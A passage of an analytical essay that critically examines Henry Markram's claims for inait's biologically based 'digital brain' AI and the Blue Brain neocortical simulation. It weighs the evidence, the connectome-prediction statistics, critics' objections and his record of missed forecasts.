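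Markram's description of today's AI is partly right. A language model does begin by learning from text that people wrote. But developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. This is participation in his sense, even if the system acts only in a game or a piece of software. Text also contains a great deal of causal knowledge that people gained by experiment, and a model can learn from it much as a doctor can learn from a clinical trial without having run it.

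Markram said that his first product, Future Complete, would let companies "extend an Excel sheet into the future". This is a strange example of participation, because an AI that learns from a spreadsheet of past sales is only observing data that doesn't react to anything it does. He also said that forecasting becomes possible once an AI can take part causally, but a barometer forecasts very well without causing anything. Correlations are usually enough for a forecast as long as the world keeps working in the same way. Causal knowledge matters more when conditions change or when a company wants to know what would happen if it acted.

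### The evidence for inait's claims

inait has made strong claims and published few details that would let outsiders check them. The abstract of a talk in October 2025, GOTO Copenhagen's *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*, describes biologically accurate copies of real brains that learn by a proprietary rule. The rule plays the part of backpropagation, the standard method in deep learning for working out how to adjust each connection. So inait did have to engineer something, even if it inherited the circuit from biology.

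The most specific figures come from a short summary of that company's work on daily.dev, based on a talk by inait's Daniel Lütgehetmann. According to the summary, a digital brain mastered the video game Pong in 11 games, where deep learning took hundreds, and such systems learn 30 to 50 times faster than conventional AI in changing interactive environments. These results are interesting if they hold up, because animals learn well from little experience. But the summary doesn't identify the deep-learning system used for comparison, or say whether both players received the same information. An AI that gets the ball's position as a number has a much easier task than one that must find it in the picture. Pong is also a poor test of how well a system handles novelty, since its rules never change.

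According to the same summary, the architecture scales to a million neurons. At Blue Brain's level of detail, about 20,000 equations per neuron, that would mean 20 billion equations for every time step. The Decoder reports Markram's claim that inait's models are designed to use less energy than existing systems, which is hard to reconcile with that much calculation. Perhaps inait has greatly simplified its neurons, as his remark to Olson about simpler derivatives suggests. If so, the accuracy of the original simulations is weaker evidence for the product.

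Justia's *Patents Assigned to INAIT SA*, which runs to August 2025, gives a better idea of what the company has worked on. Many of the patents describe feeding data into a recurrent network, looking for particular geometric patterns in its activity, and using a string of digits to record which patterns appeared. This looks a lot like liquid computing with a new kind of readout. Other patents cover encryption and image labelling. None of the abstracts mentions causal learning, though a company might well keep its most valuable method secret.

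Some independent work makes the general approach more plausible. MIT's Picower Institute describes a 2026 model, built from biological principles without training on animal data, that learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories. Its progress was almost exactly as erratic as that of animals that had done the same task. This is good evidence that a model built from biology can learn as an animal does, but the task was simple, and the result doesn't show that such a model would outperform other AI.

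inait also seems to have moved away from replacing AI altogether. According to BiopharmaTrend, its Fusion AI framework combines digital brains with large language models and other conventional methods.

### Coping with unfamiliar situations

Markram told The Innovator that robots running today's AI couldn't work independently on the moon, because the work would require acting on new information and these robots can't explore or respond to discoveries. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint from Yann LeCun, the former Meta researcher who founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. LeCun said that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world", which is why there are no domestic robots.

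A good test of part of this claim appeared two months later. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a player has to work out what to do by acting and watching what happens. A conventional AI system that did well there would be responding to something new without needing a simulated brain.

Even a perfect score would not refute a narrower form of his claim. The ARC environments are on a screen, so they don't test whether a robot could cope with moon dust or a jammed wheel. They also don't test what he calls continuous learning, in which a system keeps changing permanently as it gains experience. Still, comparing a digital brain's score with a conventional system's would be much more informative than the digital brain's record at Pong.

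### Explaining and confining a digital brain

Markram also argues that causal AI will be safer. He told The Innovator that it is the most transparent kind possible, because you can trace the chain of causes behind each decision, whereas a system based on correlations is a black box.

This confuses the causes that an AI has learned about with the causes of its own behaviour. A bank's formula that scores borrowers by income and past defaults may use only correlations, yet anyone can read it. An AI could also learn exactly what causes delays in a supply chain but store that knowledge across millions of synapses, where nobody can find it.

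Tracing the chain doesn't solve this. Engineers can already record every calculation a deep network performs, but the network is still a black box because there are far too many calculations for anyone to understand. A digital brain has the same problem. Markram told Lehrer that he couldn't make sense of even "the simplest possible circuit", two connected neurons, when he recorded from it. Combining a digital brain with a language model, as Fusion AI does, would also bring back the black box he was criticising.

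To keep AIs under control, Markram proposes giving each one a "domain of responsibility". An AI that manages a supply chain would get better at it every second but could not move into other areas. This is a sensible precaution, but it has nothing to do with causality, since a company can restrict a language model in the same way by limiting which systems it can access. Continuous learning makes control harder, because an AI that a company tests when it is delivered will have changed somewhat a year later.

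He concedes that the domain will have to be much broader for robots that explore space or mine asteroids. The method is therefore less reassuring for these robots, although they need it more. A robot that acts on its own far from Earth and learns as it goes is much harder to control than a supply-chain manager. Such robots are also his main example of what inait's technology will make possible.

In 2008 Markram told Lehrer that the ideal was a robot that is "a little bit unpredictable" and "doesn't just do what we tell it to do". He was talking about a robotic rat for research, so he can promise businesses something more obedient without contradicting himself. But he thought then that unpredictability would be a sign that the robot had a mind of its own. If inait's digital brains are as lifelike as he says, he needs to explain why they won't be unpredictable too.

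In his 2012 article, Markram asked whether it would be responsible to build a virtual brain with more cortical columns than a human one, or to combine humanlike intelligence with a million times the calculating power of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He called the question legitimate but did not answer it. inait's mission is now to achieve artificial general intelligence, according to DLD's *Henry Markram*, a conference profile from January 2026. In his interview that month, he said that the domains of such machines would eventually have to widen, but did not say who should decide when.

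## Simulation as a route to understanding the brain and treating disease

Markram wants to start building a brain before we understand it, while most neuroscientists want to understand it first. He told Discover in 2010 that we would understand the brain's design and function "way before we finish building it". He thinks this can work because a small measured part of the brain determines most of the rest.

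### How data constrain each other

Markram's argument for simulation starts with the amount of data. He told Mackenzie in 2020 that the human brain uses over 20,000 genes and 100,000 proteins, and has up to a quadrillion synapses. Maps of all this would also have to cover every age, species and disease. A computer can track trillions of these quantities while a person can follow only a few, so he wants to put them all in a single model.

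A model also exposes contradictions. If a piece of tissue has $N$ neurons and each receives $k$ synapses on average, the total number of synapses is

$$S = N \times k$$

Anyone who measures two of these can work out the third, and anyone who measures all three can catch a mistake.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), Blue Brain's main scientific paper, published in *Cell*, contains a good example. The team needed to know how densely neurons are packed. Published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, which would give their column between about 12,000 and 23,000 neurons, too few to account for its synapses. This mismatch revealed the error in the counts, but correcting it took a new experiment. The team counted again in six animals and found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or roughly 31,000 in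 the column.

Markram said in 2010 that researchers needed to measure 5 or 10 percent. In 2020 he told Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Two*, that the predictable fraction was "perhaps the most important question we need to answer". In January 2026 he told The Innovator that researchers probably needed to measure 1 percent and that the other 99 could be predicted, but he gave no calculation in that interview. He didn't say what these are percentages of.

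### 3,025 kinds of connection

Markram's favourite example is the wiring of the column, which has 55 types of neuron. Each type could in principle send synapses to every type, including its own, which makes 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible types of connection. By his account, neuroscientists took around 40 years to map about 20 of them, at more than a million dollars each. At that rate, mapping the rest would take another 6,000 years.

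His team instead looked for rules in a few of the mapped connections. (He told Mackenzie there were four rules. The Cell paper has five, applied in four stages.) Reimann, King and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, present the resulting algorithm, which works like this:

1. Find every place where an axon touches a dendrite. The column has about 638 million.
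2. Delete some of these touches at random.
3. Delete connections that have too few touches left, since connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses.
4. Delete more connections at random, which brings the spacing of synapses and the share of connected pairs into line with measurements.

About 37 million synapses remain, or one touch in seventeen. They form 1,941 of the 3,025 possible connection types, and the other 1,084 don't satisfy the rules.

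To check the prediction, the team compared it with mapped connections that they hadn't used to find the rules. Markram and colleagues report that the algorithm reproduced the number and position of synapses in every connection type that anyone had studied. This is the right kind of test, but it is small. Suppose the team had held back 15 types and the algorithm got them all right. If it is wrong about a share $q$ of all types, its chance of a perfect score is $(1-q)^{15}$, which is one in twenty when $q$ is 18 percent. So a perfect score wouldn't rule out errors in about 350 of the 1,941 types. This calculation also assumes that the mapped types are a random sample, but experimenters probably started with the cells that were easiest to find.

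The paper also predicts 184 million synapses in the column, including those formed by fibres from elsewhere, and a separate count by electron microscope gave 182 million. But the predicted total depends on how much room the dendrites have, so the close match is weak evidence of which neurons connect to which.

### What the simulated column got right

The paper's best result is that lowering calcium had the same effect on the simulated tissue as on real brain slices. Experimenters usually keep slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one per second. When the team lowered the calcium, the bursts disappeared and the firing became irregular. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change.

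They also tried to reproduce several experiments on living animals without adjusting the model to fit each one. The column responded to a simulated flick of a whisker much as real cortex does, with inhibitory cells generally firing first. It also contained "choristers", neurons that fire along with those around them, and "soloists", which don't. But the model had somewhat too many choristers, and too few cells that went quiet after the flick.

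I think these results are good evidence that the model captures something real about cortical activity. But the paper's claim to have done this "without parameter tuning" needs some qualification. The model's synapses had earlier been too weak, so the team raised the published strengths about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones. They had a reasonable argument that the old measurements were too low, and they checked the correction on ten other connection types.

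The team also chose to run the animal comparisons near the calcium level where the model switches between its two kinds of activity. One of the patterns they reproduced, a precisely timed sequence of three spikes, appeared at 1.25 millimoles per litre but not at 1.0. The paper gives 0.9 to 1.1 as the normal range in a living brain, with the level rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep.

### Too many parameters

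Many theorists think a model this detailed is bound to be meaningless, because with enough adjustable parameters it can fit any data, including data from a brain that works quite differently.

Markram accepts this for models whose parameters don't correspond to anything measurable. He says his own parameters aren't free, because measurements limit each one to a range and all the others constrain it. For example, he says each type of neuron uses roughly half of the 20,000 genes. There are about $10^{6018}$ ways to choose 10,000 genes from 20,000, and only a minuscule fraction of them occur in biology.

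This shows that the brain's parameters constrain each other, but modellers also need to know how they do so. Similarly, almost no random string of letters is English text. This makes it easy to fill in a missing letter, but it won't help you reconstruct a missing chapter.

The Cell paper shows both the danger and a sensible way to deal with it. After fitting ion channels to one neuron, the team copied the settings to other neurons of the same shape type and tested them with new stimuli. Only about 40 percent behaved like real cells, and the team discarded the rest. Testing a whole circuit this way is much harder because there are far fewer recordings to compare it with.

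Critics have also questioned whether the model needs so much detail. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, the neuroscientist Frégnac (2021) points out that much simpler models also produce spontaneous waves of activity like Blue Brain's. He cites a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who argued that much of the column's detail was probably irrelevant to some of its key predictions. The calcium result may be one of these, since it depends heavily on a simple rule, taken from earlier experiments, for how calcium affects transmitter release. Passing a test is not a reason to prefer the detailed model if a simpler one passes it too.

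### Unmeasured wiring and missing tests

Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies wiring diagrams of the brain, praised the realism of Blue Brain's neurons but not of their connections. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, he wrote "Garbage in, garbage out," objecting that nobody had measured the cortex's wiring, so Markram had assumed that synapses form by chance wherever neurons' branches collide.

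Markram replied in *In Silico*, according to the transcript from Film Platform, that the challenge is to find the least one can measure and still reconstruct the brain. He has also changed his mind about how neurons connect. In his 2009 talk, he said that neurons "choose very carefully who they connect with", but by 2020 he was telling Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that most connections are accidents of where the neurons' branches lie, with very few exceptions.

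Newer measurements support Seung on this point. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a 2025 study that combined a wiring map with recordings of the neurons' activity, found that "like-to-like" connections, between neurons with similar responses, occur across layers and visual areas. Rules based only on shape and position can't identify which neurons respond alike. The 1,941 predicted types could still be right, because they describe the wiring between types of cell, but the wiring between individual cells may matter more for what a circuit computes.

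Seung also asked how anyone would know if the simulation was wrong. In Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, the filmmaker Noah Hutton recalls Seung asking him about the activity he had seen on Blue Brain's screens: "Suppose it looked different". Hutton couldn't answer. In the film, Markram says that critics mistake Blue Brain for an ordinary model, when "for us, this is biology". That doesn't answer Seung, because a copy needs checking as much as a model does. Markram gave Mackenzie a better answer in 2020: his team holds back some data, tests the model on it, and goes back to the laboratory when the model fails. The calcium experiment was this kind of test, and results from the slices could easily have contradicted the model. But it tested the model only at the level of tissue, and Seung wanted milestones on the way to simulating a brain.

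### The watch and the squeak

Zach Mainen compares Markram's method to repairing a watch, which will run if you have all the pieces and put them back correctly. But most neuroscientists don't think they know what all the relevant pieces of a brain are, so Markram may end up with "a bunch of parts" that "doesn't tell time".

Markram replies, as he did about consciousness, that a failure would show that something is missing. I agree, but only if you can see the failure and trace it to a cause. A column of touch cortex has no obvious equivalent of telling the time. Most of its input is also missing, since only about 20 percent of its synapses come from neurons inside it. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a 2024 study that used a later and larger version, still had to inject random input into every cell to make up for absent brain regions. If that model failed to do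 something a real cortex does, it would be hard to tell whether the circuit or the substitute input caused the failure.

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, imagines Markram switching on a perfect simulation of the brain and a squeak coming out of the speaker. "What have you learned about the brain?" he asks, arguing that the copy would be as mysterious as the original.

Markram thinks a digital copy of the brain is much easier to study than the brain itself. He told The Innovator that it gives researchers "X-Ray vision", with access to every neuron and synapse at once. The Cell paper used this access to silence whole layers in turn. Blocking the upper layers pushed the network towards synchronised firing, and blocking the deeper ones did the opposite. It would be very hard to do this so cleanly in an animal.

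They also disagree about what counts as understanding. Markram told Mackenzie that we can claim to understand the brain only once we have described every component and interaction mathematically. Sejnowski wants a way to make sense of the signals, which a list of components can't provide. Blue Brain's collaborators have moved somewhat closer to the theorists' view. In 2020 Markram praised their tool Neuron_Reduce, which simplifies a detailed neuron model while preserving its responses to input. If the tool works, much of the detail isn't needed to explain what the neuron does.

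### Finding the fault in the circuit

Markram views brain disease as a fault in a circuit. He told Discover that for every neurological disease, nobody knew which pathway, synapse or receptor was malfunctioning in the column, or what the drugs did to it. With a good model, researchers could introduce a suspected fault, see whether the symptoms appear, and then test drugs on the simulated circuit. He said this could cut the cost of drug discovery by 70 or 80 percent. A prototype already existed, and he expected the first uses within two or three years.

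Working backwards from a symptom to its cause is harder than Markram suggests. In the Cell paper, raising the calcium, blocking the upper layers and blocking certain inhibitory cells all pushed the network towards synchrony. A doctor who saw too much synchrony in a patient couldn't tell from the model which of these had happened. It's also not clear what symptom of depression or schizophrenia a model of a small piece of rat cortex could show.

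Disease also weakens the constraint argument. Markram's team learned its rules from healthy young rats. Some of those rules may not hold in a diseased brain, and researchers would then need measurements from diseased tissue.

The models also lacked molecular detail. Markram told Mackenzie in 2020 that drugs target molecules, so testing them on a computer requires "models that contain molecules". The 2015 column used equations for electrical current to represent each of its 13 classes of ion channel. That might be enough to study a drug that blocks one of those channels, but not to design a new drug.

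In the same series of interviews, Markram said that neuroscience had failed to turn its advances into new treatments and that "we still lack a strategy to turn this around". He was explaining his impatience with the whole field, but ten years earlier he had presented simulation as the strategy. When Mackenzie asked about Blue Brain's impact, he listed 170 papers, over 31,000 model neurons, and a large amount of software and data. He mentioned no treatment and no case where a simulation had led a company to pursue or drop a drug, either then or in his January 2026 account of the finished project. The data may still prove useful, and he expects the project's recordings of potassium channels to help with drug screening.

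Other researchers are now trying to model the human brain without building it from cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This approach has the advantage of using data from living human brains, but each point in a brain scan averages over thousands of neurons, so the model couldn't identify a faulty type of synapse, which is what Markram wanted to find.

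### Forecasts

Markram was once very cautious about how long brain simulation would take. In May 2006, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said that Blue Brain was "probably going to outlive all of us". Three years later he estimated that simulating a human brain would take ten years.

| When and where | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Boston University | Rat column within two years; human brain perhaps not in our lifetime | 2008 | Column built |
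| 2008, to Lehrer | Complete rat brain within two years | 2010 | Missed |
| 2009, TED talk by Markram | Human brain within ten years | 2019 | Missed |
| 2010, Discover | Whole rat brain in three years; human brain possible within ten, given funding | 2013 and 2020 | Neither built |
| About 2014, Film Platform | Detailed mouse brain in four years | 2018 | Missed; mouse neocortex modelled by 2019 |
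| 2020, Mackenzie | First draft of whole mouse brain; human brain not on the roadmap | 2024–2028 | Only parts built, by his account in January 2026 |

Markram's estimates of the time left to simulate a whole rodent brain rose from two years to three, then four, then between four and eight. They should have fallen if the project was on schedule. Over the same period, he switched from the rat to the mouse, an easier target because its brain has far fewer neurons.

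When Mackenzie asked Markram in 2020 whether he had failed, Markram said his public statements were "more vision statements of what we would like to do". He said the media had turned them into something different, while the grants set out detailed scientific milestones that independent reviewers checked.

The recording of the TED talk doesn't support the part about the media. Markram opened by saying that "our mission" was to build a detailed model of the human brain. He closed with "We can do it within 10 years", and added that if they succeeded they would send a hologram to speak at TED. He said "can" and "if", so this was less than a promise, and the hologram was probably a joke, but he gave the ten-year figure himself. A colleague, Eilif Muller, suggests in the film that Markram had made the date depend on money. Markram did say this to Discover the following year, but he set no such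 condition in the talk.

Markram sometimes tried to lower expectations. Frégnac quotes him telling Science in 2011 that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, a facility that scientists would book for half a day to test a hypothesis. Yet around 2014 he told Hutton on camera that he had to "tone down the message" about the human brain, and that it was going to happen anyway, which suggests he believed the forecast.

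I find the "vision" part of his explanation more convincing, because he seems to choose dates partly for their effect on people. Near the end of the film he and his colleagues discuss whether to aim for 2030, 2040 or 2050, and he says 2050 "makes people think beyond the boundaries". He also told Mackenzie that an ambitious timeline forces scientists to work out what a goal requires. That may be a good way to run a laboratory, but such dates will mislead listeners who take them as estimates, including some who decide on funding.

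Markram's other explanation was that he had expected neuroscientists to share far more data, in standard formats, than they did. This is probably true, but it is hard to reconcile with the constraint argument. If 5 or 10 percent of the data is enough to predict almost everything else, a shortage of data shouldn't have hindered the work so much. Either the necessary fraction is larger than he thought, or it has to include particular measurements that nobody had made.

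The teams later built more than the original column. Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2024), for example, modelled one whole region of the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*. Markram told The Innovator in January 2026 that researchers can now use his software to build a simulated human brain themselves, "if they have the money".
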